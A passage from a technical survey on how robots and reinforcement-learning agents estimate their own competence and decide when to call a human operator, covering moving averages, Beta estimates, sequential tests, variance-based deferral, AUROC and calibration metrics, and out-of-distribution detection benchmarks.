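If the episodes are independent and the true success rate p stays constant, the variance of the exponential average settles at

Var[c] = p(1 − p) · a/(2 − a)

A plain average of n outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the exponential average is as noisy as a plain average of (2 − a)/a episodes, which is its effective sample size. *EWMACHART Statement*, from the manual for the SAS statistics software, gives the same relation solved for a, with a = 2/(w + 1) matching a plain average of w episodes. For a = 0.1 the effective sample size is 19 episodes, and at a true success rate of 0.9 the standard error is about 0.07.

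Suppose the success rate then falls to 0.5, perhaps because the pavements have iced over. After t more episodes the expected average is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^t, which takes 7 episodes to fall below 0.7. A fixed window of 19 episodes is equally noisy but takes 10, because it gives the newest outcomes no extra weight. After 19 episodes, however, the window contains only outcomes from after the drop and its expected value is 0.5, while the exponential average is still at 0.55.

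A smaller a gives a steadier average but a slower response:

| a | Effective sample (episodes) | Standard error at a rate of 0.9 | Episodes to fall below 0.7 after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99 | 0.03 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.13 | 2 |

With a = 0.3, a single failure takes the average from 0.9 to 0.63, so a robot that defers below 0.7 would call its operator after almost every failure. With a = 0.1, it would take three failures in a row for the robot to call the operator. Roberts designed the average for control charts, which set the alarm a fixed number of standard errors from the normal level. The example in the lecture notes uses three standard errors, which would put the alarm at 0.69 for a = 0.1.

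According to the notes, successive values of the average are also highly correlated. When a is 0.1, the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.9, so an average that stays low for three episodes is much weaker evidence than three independent low readings. The outcomes may be correlated too. If ice lasts a week, for example, failures cluster and the average is noisier than the formula predicts.

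### What a short record can show

After 20 successes in a row, a fixed-window average of 20 episodes is 1, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be about 14%. A robot with failure rate f has probability (1 − f)^20 of succeeding 20 times in a row, which is 5% when f is 0.139. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 successes in a row.

A Beta-Bernoulli estimate tracks this uncertainty. It represents the unknown success rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure. The estimated rate is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. If both parameters start at 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely, five successes in a row give a 74% probability that the true rate is above 0.8, and 20 in a row give 99%. A plain average is 1 in both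 cases. The robot can therefore defer until the probability that its success rate is high enough reaches, say, 95%.

The ordinary Beta estimate gives old and new episodes equal weight, so it reacts more slowly as the record grows. The program can prevent this by multiplying both counts by 1 − a before adding each outcome. If the counts start at zero, the estimated rate is exactly the exponential average with the start-up correction. When a is 0.1, the discounted counts add up to about 10, while the effective sample size is 19. The spread is therefore slightly too wide, and the robot will defer a little more often than it needs to.

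Sequential tests are for narrower questions, such as whether the success rate is still 0.9 or has fallen to 0.5. Each outcome adds to a running total the logarithm of a ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the lower rate divided by its probability under the higher one. A failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and a success adds ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The sequential probability ratio test, with error rates of 5% in both directions, stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94. Two failures at the start are enough to choose the lower rate, and six successes are enough to choose the higher one. So few are needed because 0.5 and 0.9 are far apart, and six successes do not show that the rate is exactly 0.9. The thresholds also allow for checking after every episode, whereas a 95% bound recomputed each time has more than a 5% chance of being wrong at some point.

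For continuous monitoring, the cumulative sum (cusum) method resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long run of old successes cannot hide a recent decline. With the alarm threshold set at 4, false alarms are on average at least e⁴, or about 55, episodes apart. If the outcomes are failure, success, failure and failure, the total goes to 1.61, 1.02, 2.63 and then 4.24, which triggers the alarm on the fourth episode. An exponential average that starts at 0.9 with a = 0.1 falls below 0.7 on the same episode. Montana State University describes the two methods as roughly equivalent for detecting a shift, but the average also provides a forecast of the next value. With the cusum, an engineer must choose the lower rate in advance.

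### What one average leaves out

An average over all episodes does not depend on the robot's current state. Suppose a robot makes 80% of its trips on clear pavements, where it succeeds 95% of the time without help, and 20% on ice, where it succeeds only 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.82. If it asks for help when its average is below 0.7, it will usually go ahead alone on ice, and if the threshold is 0.9, it will usually ask for help on clear pavements too. Neither threshold distinguishes the two kinds of trip, because the average at the start of a trip is the same for both.

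Deferral also biases the average. Suppose the robot learns to call its operator on every icy trip, and the operator always delivers the parcel. The average then depends on how the program records those trips:

| What the program does with icy trips | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.95 |
| Counts them as successes | 0.96 |
| Counts them as failures | 0.76 |

The robot's success rate would be 0.82 if it made every trip alone, and none of these figures matches that. The first has a selection bias because it leaves out the hard cases. An engineer who saw 0.95 and stopped the robot from calling for help would find that seven in ten icy deliveries failed. The second counts the operator's successes as the robot's. The third counts every request for help as a failure, although the robot would have managed some of those trips alone.

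If the robot uses the average to decide when to defer, these biases can also change its behaviour. Suppose three failures have lowered the average from 0.9 to 0.66 and the robot now hands every trip to the operator. If the program leaves those trips out, the average stays at 0.66 and the robot never takes control again. If the program counts them as successes, two such trips raise the average to 0.72 and the robot goes back to driving alone, although its driving has not improved. If the program counts them as failures, the average falls towards zero.

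### Repairing the record

One fix is to keep a separate average for each type of task, such as icy and clear trips. This helps only if the robot can identify the type before it sets off and if success rates vary little within a type. Each average also includes fewer outcomes. With ten equally common types, it takes about 70 trips to collect the 7 episodes needed to detect the drop in one of them.

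A Beta estimate can reduce this problem by starting each type of route from the overall record. If the overall success rate is 0.9, the program can start with α = 9 and β = 1, which gives the overall record the weight of ten trips. After two failures on a new type, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, while the raw average is zero. The engineer has to choose the weight. If it is too large, the robot will take a long time to learn that a new route is dangerous.

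Separate averages do not correct the selection bias, since a robot that always calls for help on ice still has no record of driving alone there. It needs random autonomous trials, in which it drives itself on a small share of the trips where it would normally defer. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, 200 of them on ice, and drives alone on a random tenth of the icy ones. Each of these 20 trials represents ten icy trips, so if 6 succeed, they represent 60 successes. Adding the 760 successes on clear pavements gives 820 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 0.82.

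The trials in this example also cause 14 failed deliveries, and after 20 trials the success rate for ice still has a standard error of 0.10. An operator can stand by to prevent harm, but the program must then count a trial as a failure if the operator interrupts it to prevent one. If even a supervised trial is too dangerous, the program can record the action the policy would have taken and compare it with the operator's. Disagreement is weaker evidence than a failed trip, because the policy and the operator may choose different roads that both lead to the door.

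### Widening a learner's control during training

Some training methods use measured performance to decide how much of a task a learner should control. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a fixed guide policy acts for the first h steps of each episode and the learner acts for the rest. At first the guide gets close to the goal, so the learner only has to finish the task. As the learner's performance improves, h shrinks in stages until the learner controls the whole episode.

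The initial h is the average number of steps the guide needs to solve the task. The program tests performance at regular intervals and averages the last five results for simulated mazes and robot hands, or the last three for a simulated grasping arm. It moves to the next stage when this average comes within a set tolerance of the best previous average. Uchendu and colleagues mostly describe this as a test of guide and learner together, though one appendix refers to the learner alone. A high combined score early in training may mostly reflect the guide, which is the same problem as counting rescued trips as successes. The relative threshold, taken literally, would also let a learner that always fails move on, because its latest average of zero equals its previous best.

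One experiment compared three window lengths and three tolerances in a large maze. Averaged over the window lengths, the final reward was about 70 with tolerances of 0% and 5%, and 54 with 15%. The researchers attribute the lower reward to learners moving on before mastering a stage. Each combination had only one training run, and the results for different windows followed no clear pattern, so the experiment does not show which window is best.

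One variant chose h at random in every episode instead of basing it on measured performance, which helps show how much the trigger matters. In one large maze with 100,000 recorded steps of earlier experience, the performance-based version scored 36, the random version 18 and ordinary fine-tuning 3. When a simulated arm had to grasp a specified object, with 2,000 demonstrations, the random version had a success rate of 0.57 and the performance-based version 0.52. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting the learner in useful states, as Uchendu and colleagues suggest.

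*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly uses a moving average of the success rate to decide when to reduce a guide's role. The guide is a conventional controller that lands a simulated rocket only 8% of the time. In each episode it acts for a random length of time, up to a set maximum, before the learner takes over. The moving average starts at zero, and after each round of training in which it is at least 0.3, the program reduces the maximum by 1/1,500 of its original value. The guide alone could not reach 0.3, so most of the successes that trigger these reductions have to come from the learner.

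Jiang and colleagues reduce h gradually because lowering it in fixed stages suddenly starts the learner from states it has never seen. They argue that this can ruin what it has learned if it trains only on fresh experience. They did not test this argument directly, since they left the staged version out of their experiments as incompatible with their training method. They tested the random version, and its success rate rose at first and then stopped improving. Their own method landed the rocket in 97% of a million simulated starts after a second round of training, in which the first learned policy served as the guide.

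In this method, the guide's maximum share never increases again, even if the success rate later falls. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a failed landing only adds training data, but a deployed robot may need to return control to its operator. The average also suits training better than deployment, because the trainer wants to know how well the learner does over the whole range of starts, while a robot at a junction needs an estimate for that junction.

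### Forecasting from the variance of return

An agent can get such an estimate by learning how much the outcome varies from each state. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called HULA. The agent requests help when the variance of its return, the discounted sum of future rewards, exceeds a threshold. The method needs no expert during training.

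The method extends Q-learning, which estimates the expected return Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. HULA also learns M(s, a), the expected square of the return. If r is the next reward and R′ is the return after it, the total return is R = r + γR′, and squaring this gives

R² = r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′²

After each step, training therefore moves M(s, a) towards

r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q there. The variance is M(s, a) − Q(s, a)². The update printed in the paper lacks the r in the middle term, which gives wrong answers whenever r is not 1 and Q is not zero.

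Suppose a move gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the robot has an even chance of a return of 10 or 0, with γ = 0.9. In that state, Q is 5 and M is 50. For the move, Q is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 and M is 1 − 9 + 40.5 = 32.5, so the variance is 32.5 − 12.25 = 20.25. This is γ² = 0.81 times the next state's variance of 25, as expected, because the fixed reward adds no uncertainty.

Singi and colleagues tested HULA in simulated grid worlds. In two of them, the agent knew its position but the floor was slippery, so it moved as intended with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. In a third, the agent saw only the surrounding 5 × 5 cells, and some places looked identical. They compared the learned variances with values from repeated simulation. Of the ten states with the highest learned variance, eight were also in the true top ten in a world with traps, six in a world with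 a risky shortcut and seven in the world with limited sight. In the shortcut world, however, only one of the top five was correct, which matters if the agent can make only a few calls.

The rival agent treated calling the expert as an extra action with a penalty and made about 70,000 calls during training in the slippery worlds. HULA did about as well in the trap world and better in the world with limited sight when the budget was more than two and up to eight calls. The rival earned more in the shortcut world because it had learned to head for the shortcut and call for help there, while the HULA agent, trained without an expert, went around. An agent can use a confidence score to decide when to ask for help on its chosen route, but the score does not help it plan a route that makes use of the expert.

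The slippery-floor results may overstate how much a real operator could help. The simulated expert's moves never slipped, so calling the expert removed the randomness as well as supplying the best action. A delivery robot told by an operator to turn left could still slip on icy pavement.

Variance also does not measure the chance of failure. If success brings a return of 10 and failure brings zero, the variance is 100p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The variance is 9 whether the robot succeeds or fails nine times in ten, and zero when failure is certain. Singi and colleagues argue that help can make less difference when the outcome is certain, but a robot that is certain to fail may need its operator most. HULA also learns the expected return, so an agent could defer when the variance is high or the expected return is low.

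### Simulating the task before starting

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the framework from which the doughnut truck came, forecasts outcomes by running the policy many times in a simulator. The program records the total reward z of each run and compares it with z*, the lowest total the user would accept. It averages the amount by which runs exceed z*, counting the others as zero, to get the upper partial moment U. The average shortfall, with successful runs counted as zero, is the lower partial moment L. In its simplest form, the framework's outcome assessment is then

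I = (U − L) / (U + L)

which ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds z*. If a task has an even chance of ending 25 above the threshold or 5 below it, U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is 0.67. A version that counts only whether each run passes the threshold gives zero for the same task.

Israelsen and colleagues set z* so that a run counted as successful if the truck reached the customer within a time limit without being captured. In one typical case, 10,000 simulated runs ended in capture slightly more often than in delivery, so the score was negative even though the policy was optimal for the simulated task. They also changed the roads while keeping the rewards the same. The score was lowest where the truck could not escape the gang and rose with the number of escape routes. A moving average from earlier trips could not have distinguished these road layouts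 in advance.

The score can hide rare, large losses. A 90% chance of gaining 10 with a 10% chance of losing 30 gives a score of 0.5, and so does an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and suggest checking several thresholds or giving large losses more weight. The forecast also depends on what the simulator includes. If it leaves out ice, none of the 10,000 runs will include ice, so its forecasts may need calibration against real outcomes.

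Two experiments tested whether these forecasts help people decide when to rely on a machine. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people to guide a simulated robot past craters, switching between manual and automatic control as they liked. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulated runs. Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without them, although participants also abandoned more tasks. The reports did not significantly raise participants' trust in the robot, so the benefit probably came from better decisions about when to take over or stop.

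Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, describe a test in which 255 people decided in 40 cases whether to send out the truck. Seeing a report of the outcome assessment, of the quality of the truck's planning method, or of both greatly improved their total scores and hardly changed how long they took to decide.

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts real results from general-purpose robots and asked how well they could judge a new task. Participants wanted to see both success rates from earlier evaluations and the robot's own estimate for the new task. The researchers used measured success rates as stand-ins for the robot's estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether robots can produce such estimates themselves.

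One of the five indicators in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence covers past experience, but Israelsen and colleagues have not yet worked out how to compute it. A Beta estimate is one simple way to combine a forecast with a record of past results. If simulation predicts a success rate of 0.8 on a new route, the robot can start with α = 8 and β = 2, which gives the forecast the weight of ten trips. After one success and three failures on that route, the estimate falls to 9/14, or 0.64.

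## Testing whether a score predicts mistakes

An engineer can test a confidence score by recording it while the policy acts, labelling each case good or bad, and checking whether the bad cases show lower confidence. Most tests use uncertainty scores, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which should be higher for bad cases than for good ones. The result depends heavily on what the engineer counts as bad.

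### What counts as a bad case

| Bad case | How to label it | How the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar state | change the environment after training | the policy may cope with the change |
| A wrong action | compare it with an expert's choice | the policy and the expert may pick different good roads |
| A failed episode | check whether the parcel arrived | one wrong turn marks every step of the trip as bad |
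| A state where calling would have helped | run the task with and without the expert | the answer depends on who the expert is |

A score can detect unfamiliar states perfectly without predicting mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot reaches 1,000 junctions, 200 of them under snow, which it never met in training. It takes the wrong road 5% of the time in both conditions, so it makes 10 mistakes on snow and 40 elsewhere. If the robot calls its operator whenever a score that is high only on snow is high, it makes 200 calls and avoids 10 of the 50 mistakes. It could expect to avoid the same number by calling at 200 junctions picked at random.

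A score that predicts every failed delivery could still be useless for deferral, for instance if all the failures come from a locked gate that the operator cannot open either.

Published results also show that methods that are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs are not always better at predicting mistakes. *probly* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on the ImageNet photo collection. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images, but they had no such clear lead when the task was to withhold doubtful predictions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sorts robot runs into four groups by whether the situation was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. A score that predicts failure should be higher for familiar failures than for unfamiliar successes. With one novelty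 detector tested in the paper, only 24% of the successful runs finished without an alarm.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism of detectors built on a trained classifier. These detectors measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, but an input from a new source may do neither. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds that researchers often test only on changes that alter the correct answer. Many real failures come from changes that leave it the same, such as the dimmer light at a familiar junction at dusk.

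### AUROC

The most common summary of such a test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that do. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half.

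Suppose two wrong turns have divergences of 0.6 and 0.3 bits, and three correct turns have divergences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. Pairing each wrong turn with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong turn has the higher divergence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to mistakes gives 0.5 on average.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so measuring the divergence in nats instead of bits does not change it. It also does not reflect how good the policy is. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a flaw. If a policy makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 steps and its operator can answer 100 requests for help, at least 200 mistakes remain even with an AUROC of 1. A policy that makes only 10 mistakes in the same number of steps would be safer, even if its score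 predicted them no better than chance.

### When mistakes are rare

Suppose 1% of 1,000 steps are mistakes, and a threshold catches 80% of the mistakes while flagging 10% of the good steps. The robot then makes about 107 requests. Eight of them catch a mistake, 99 are needless, and two mistakes go ahead without a request. If the policy made mistakes on 20% of its steps, the same two rates would give a very different workload:

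| Mistakes in 1,000 steps | Caught | Good steps flagged | Requests | Requests that catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 107 | 7.5% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |

If the score has only two values, high and low, the AUROC is 0.85 in both rows. An operator may stop paying attention to requests after finding that 12 of every 13 are needless. When mistakes are rare, the most effective improvement is to flag fewer good steps. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% reduces the number of requests from 107 to about 18, and eight of those are still for real mistakes.

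Precision is the share of requests that catch a mistake, and recall is the share of mistakes caught. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on how common mistakes are. A random score gets an AUPRC of about 0.01 in the first row and 0.2 in the second.

*DreamTest* (2026), which predicts the test conditions under which a trained agent will fail, reports both AUROC and AUPRC. On one set of unfamiliar conditions, the AUROC was 0.81 but the AUPRC was only 0.20. On another set, the AUROC was lower, at 0.75, but the AUPRC was higher, at 0.48, probably because failures were more common there. The second result is better for an operator who has to answer the alarms, but someone comparing only the AUROCs would conclude the opposite.

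The test is also imprecise when mistakes are rare. A catch rate of 80% measured on ten mistakes has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, no matter how many good steps the recording contains.

### Calibration

Some scores are meant to be probabilities, such as a robot's stated chance of choosing the right road. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and what happens. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

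ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |observed_b − stated_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the observed success rate and the average stated probability in that bin. Suppose the robot's stated probability is 0.9 at 100 junctions, where it chooses correctly 80 times, and 0.6 at another 100, where it chooses correctly 60 times. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

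A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing when to ask for help. If a policy is right 99% of the time and assigns 0.99 confidence at every junction, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every junction has the same score. Halving every probability ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Calibration matters when the robot has to weigh the chance of a mistake against the penalty for asking for help, because that comparison needs an actual probability.

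The formula requires a probability, so it does not apply directly to a divergence of 0.39 bits. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead divides test cases into 20 equal groups by uncertainty and checks that accuracy is higher in the groups with lower uncertainty. An engineer could then use each group's mistake rate as the probability of a mistake for new cases with similar scores. This takes a lot of data if mistakes are rare. For example, 1,000 steps with ten mistakes would average half a mistake per group.

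### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how the robot's mistake rate changes as it defers more often. Coverage is the share of cases the robot handles alone, and selective risk is the mistake rate on those cases. In the example with 107 requests, the robot handles 893 steps alone and makes two mistakes, so its coverage is 89.3% and its selective risk is 0.22%. If it never asked, its mistake rate would be 1%.

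Moving the threshold gives the rest of the curve. If the score predicts mistakes, the risk falls as the robot defers more cases. A random score gives a flat line at the overall error rate (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026), so the robot would still make mistakes on 1% of the cases it kept. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* also reports the coverage at a chosen risk, which is more useful to an engineer who has to keep mistakes below, say, 0.5%.

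Traub and colleagues object that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. If 100 decisions include one mistake, that mistake adds 0.052 to the area when it is the most confident decision, but only 0.007 when it ranks fiftieth. It counts about seven times as much in the first case because it is a large share of the few decisions kept at low coverage.

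Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of undetected mistakes by all the cases, including the deferred ones, and call the result generalised risk. In the example with 107 requests, it is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The same two placements of a single mistake now add 0.010 and 0.005, a ratio of about two. The area under this new curve is the average risk of an undetected mistake across all levels of coverage. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the measure substantially altered the rankings on five.

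All these curves come from classification, where deferring one case has no effect on the next. A robot that hands control to an operator at one junction ends up somewhere different from where it would have gone alone, and its next decisions may be easier or harder. A curve computed from recordings of the robot driving alone therefore only estimates how it would perform with an operator.

### The 2022 benchmark on PPO agents

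Before 2022, nearly all tests of whether reinforcement learning agents could detect unfamiliar states used Q-learning. Bykovets and colleagues extended them to PPO, which trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each state. They tested PPO on four Atari games and four tasks in which a simulated body has to run, walk or swim.

One study compared Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect, ensembles and Masksembles, each with four sub-models or four passes. Policy uncertainty was the standard deviation of the policy's outputs across the four, and value uncertainty was the spread of the critic's estimates.

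Familiar states came from each trained agent's own runs. For the simulated bodies, unfamiliar states came from runs with altered gravity, wind or friction, or with body parts 1.5 to 2.5 times their normal size. For the games, they came from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached. Bykovets and colleagues chose these unfamiliar states over images with added noise because an agent might really encounter such states.

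The table gives the average reward and the AUROC for policy uncertainty.

| Environment | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, dropout | Reward, Masksembles | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, Masksembles | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 2,015 | 2,674 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 5,190 | 2,471 | 4,885 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 657 | 2,328 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
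| Swimmer | 179 | 78 | 151 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 3,445 | 3,524 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 2,169 | 1,856 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 584 | 562 | 648 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 707 | 587 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Masksembles had a higher AUROC than dropout in six of the eight environments and the highest of the four methods in four. It averaged 0.77, compared with about 0.62 for dropout. DropConnect ranged from 0.28 to 0.77.

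In the games, the highest action probability gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53, and the entropy of the averaged distribution gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53. Monteiro and colleagues' frozen-lake agents compare this same entropy with a threshold. The result may not carry over to their task, which is different, but it is a reason to test the threshold rule before relying on it.

Training with dropout reduced the reward by a third to more than three quarters for the simulated bodies, and by 4% to 18% in the games. The settings had been tuned for plain PPO, so the reduction might be smaller with settings tuned for dropout. An agent that earns half as much reward on Ant because it was trained with dropout to estimate uncertainty would still need a lot of help to make up the difference.

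The ensemble's AUROC of 0.98 on Walker2d is misleading. Bykovets and colleagues explain that the policy had collapsed, and its runs varied so little that any other state was easy to distinguish from them. Its reward was 129, compared with 2,959 for plain PPO. Because the familiar states came from each method's own runs, the methods were tested on different data, and an AUROC means little unless the reward is reported with it.

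The benchmark also tests whether a score detects unfamiliar conditions, which don't always cause mistakes. Bykovets and colleagues checked that the agents did badly on the unseen game levels, but a simulated body may still walk well in a light wind. An alarm there counts as correct even if the agent doesn't need help.

### Why PPO makes sampling difficult

PPO is an on-policy method, meaning each update uses only data collected by the latest version of the policy. Bykovets and colleagues let each of four sub-models act in its own copies of the environment, then trained all four on the pooled data, so three quarters of each sub-model's training data came from the other three. The sub-models must differ for their disagreement to be informative, but the more they differ, the less suitable the pooled data are for training any one of them. The researchers blame this conflict for the ensembles'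 very low rewards.

When ensemble members were trained separately on Swimmer, members acting alone earned an average reward of 171, close to plain PPO's 179, but the ensemble earned only 0.4 when it acted on their combined output. Each member had probably learned a good way to swim that was incompatible with the others'. Members like these disagree in familiar states too, and the AUROC was only 0.39.

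Another difficulty is that the set of familiar states changes during training. Unlike an image classifier, which has a fixed training set, a PPO agent stops visiting some states as its policy improves and may forget what it learned there. Bykovets and colleagues therefore treat only the states near the final policy's own paths as familiar, even if the agent often visited other states early in training.

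A separate search covered 190 combinations of settings for each method on each simulated body, with random noise as the unfamiliar condition. Adding sub-models improved detection, while reward stayed level or fell slightly. Raising the dropout rate tended to reduce reward without noticeably improving detection. Masksembles had the largest share of settings that did well on both detection and reward, probably because its designer can choose how much the masks overlap.

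### An AUROC below 0.5

Dropout's AUROC of 0.37 on HalfCheetah means that a random state with altered physics had a higher uncertainty score than a random normal one only 37% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. The agent therefore tended to look more certain when its body or surroundings had changed, which Bykovets and colleagues call particularly dangerous. A robot that called its operator when this score was high would tend to call more often in familiar conditions than in changed ones.

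Reversing the score would turn 0.37 into 0.63. However, the same change would turn dropout's 0.91 on Seaquest into 0.09, and an engineer would need labelled unfamiliar states to know which environments require it.

This can happen in at least two ways. Verdoja and Kyrki found that the spread from dropout near the output grows with the size of the output, so a change that makes the policy's movements smaller could also make it look more certain. Familiar states can also have high scores for reasons unrelated to novelty. On Ant, value uncertainty was high at the start of each episode, when the body was still in the air and no action made much difference.

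### Benchmarks since 2024

Later benchmarks in reinforcement learning have mostly tested separate detectors that watch the environment, rather than the spread of the policy's own actions. They are useful here mainly for how they design their tests.

Earlier tests usually added either a sudden change or noise that was independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a smudge on a camera lens produces the same error step after step. They trained agents with random noise present. Then, partway through an episode, they made each step's noise depend on earlier noise without making it stronger.

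The leading detector at the time, PEDM, uses an ensemble to predict the next state and raises its score when the prediction is wrong. In the simplest of the new tests, its AUROC was 0.51 when the noise depended on the previous step and 0.50 when it depended on the step before that. DEXTER, a new detector that computes statistics over the last ten steps, scored 0.89 and 0.83. But on the older tests with severe changes, PEDM was usually far better. For example, with strong noise added to the actions of a cart balancing a pole, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER scored 0.55. Neither detector is better in general, and a benchmark with only one kind of change can make either look better.

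Nasvytis and colleagues also measured how many steps passed before an alarm, since an AUROC does not include a rule for when to raise one. DEXTER and PEDM, the two detectors, both used a cumulative sum for this. In the simplest test, DEXTER raised an alarm after an average of 20 to 28 steps, while PEDM averaged 200, the value recorded when no alarm came.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) found a flaw in comparing scores from before and after a fault in the same episode. Scores can drift as an episode goes on, even if nothing is wrong. On fault-free runs of a simulated moon lander, one detector separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The paper therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run that started identically, and that detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The 2022 PPO benchmark did not match steps in this way,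 so drift may have affected its figures too.

Even with matched steps, a good AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.87 over nine kinds of fault, but took 272 of the 334 steps remaining in the episode to raise an alarm. It was slow because its threshold was the highest score seen on normal validation data. Disagreement between ensemble members had an AUROC of 0.72 and took 132 steps. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, ensemble disagreement would also have flagged 64% of the clean steps, and PEDM would have flagged 38%.

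Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of one fault that exaggerated the lander's movements. PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.61 for the mildest version to 0.93 for the strongest. Choosing a severe enough fault can therefore make almost any detector look good. They tested one policy in one simulated task and present the results as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of detectors.

Timing also matters for predicting failed episodes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested language-model agents on long tasks and computed the AUROC at 11 points from start to finish. The agents' stated confidence at the final step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, but early uncertainty was not a useful predictor, and by the final step it is usually too late for an expert to help. Römer and colleagues give less credit for late warnings: a correct alarm halfway through an episode counts as 0.5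 instead of 1. They also found that scores added up over a whole episode look accurate partly because failed runs last longer.

The most direct test measures how much the agent gains by asking. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, let a simulated expert take control whenever the agent's rule called for it, and subtracted a penalty for each step under the expert:

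reward after penalty = R − αR̄

R is the reward for the step, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for asking for help. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over to the expert earns about zero. Each rule was run at several values of α and ranked by the area under the resulting curve, so the ranking did not depend on a single penalty.

In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, no method was best in more than three. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Random asking is therefore an essential baseline, because a score that cannot beat it adds nothing, whatever its AUROC.

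Simple scores from a single network, including entropy and the highest action probability, did significantly better than a dedicated detector of unfamiliar states in 10 of the 19 environments. The same scores stayed near chance in the PPO benchmark. The two studies used different tasks, but a score can evidently be poor at detecting new states and still be a better guide to when help is useful. Danesh and colleagues also trained a rule directly on the test tasks with access to the expert. In 10 environments it earned substantially more reward than the best method without that access, so the existing scores still missed many moments when asking for help would have helped.

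## Deciding when to hand over control

A robot that computes a confidence score at each step still needs a rule for when to call its operator. The rule has to combine the scores from successive steps, compare the result with a threshold, and specify when the operator returns control.

### Combining scores over time

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, built such a rule, called UAIL, for a simulated car. They used the driving network of Codevilla and colleagues, which takes a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and returns a steering angle and a throttle value. For every camera frame, the program runs the network 20 times with dropout and sorts the outputs into bins. It computes their entropy H, their variation ratio VR, their average distance SD from the commonest value, and the KL divergence TD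 between the distributions for the current and previous frames. The score for the frame is

U = (TD · H · VR + λ · SD)²

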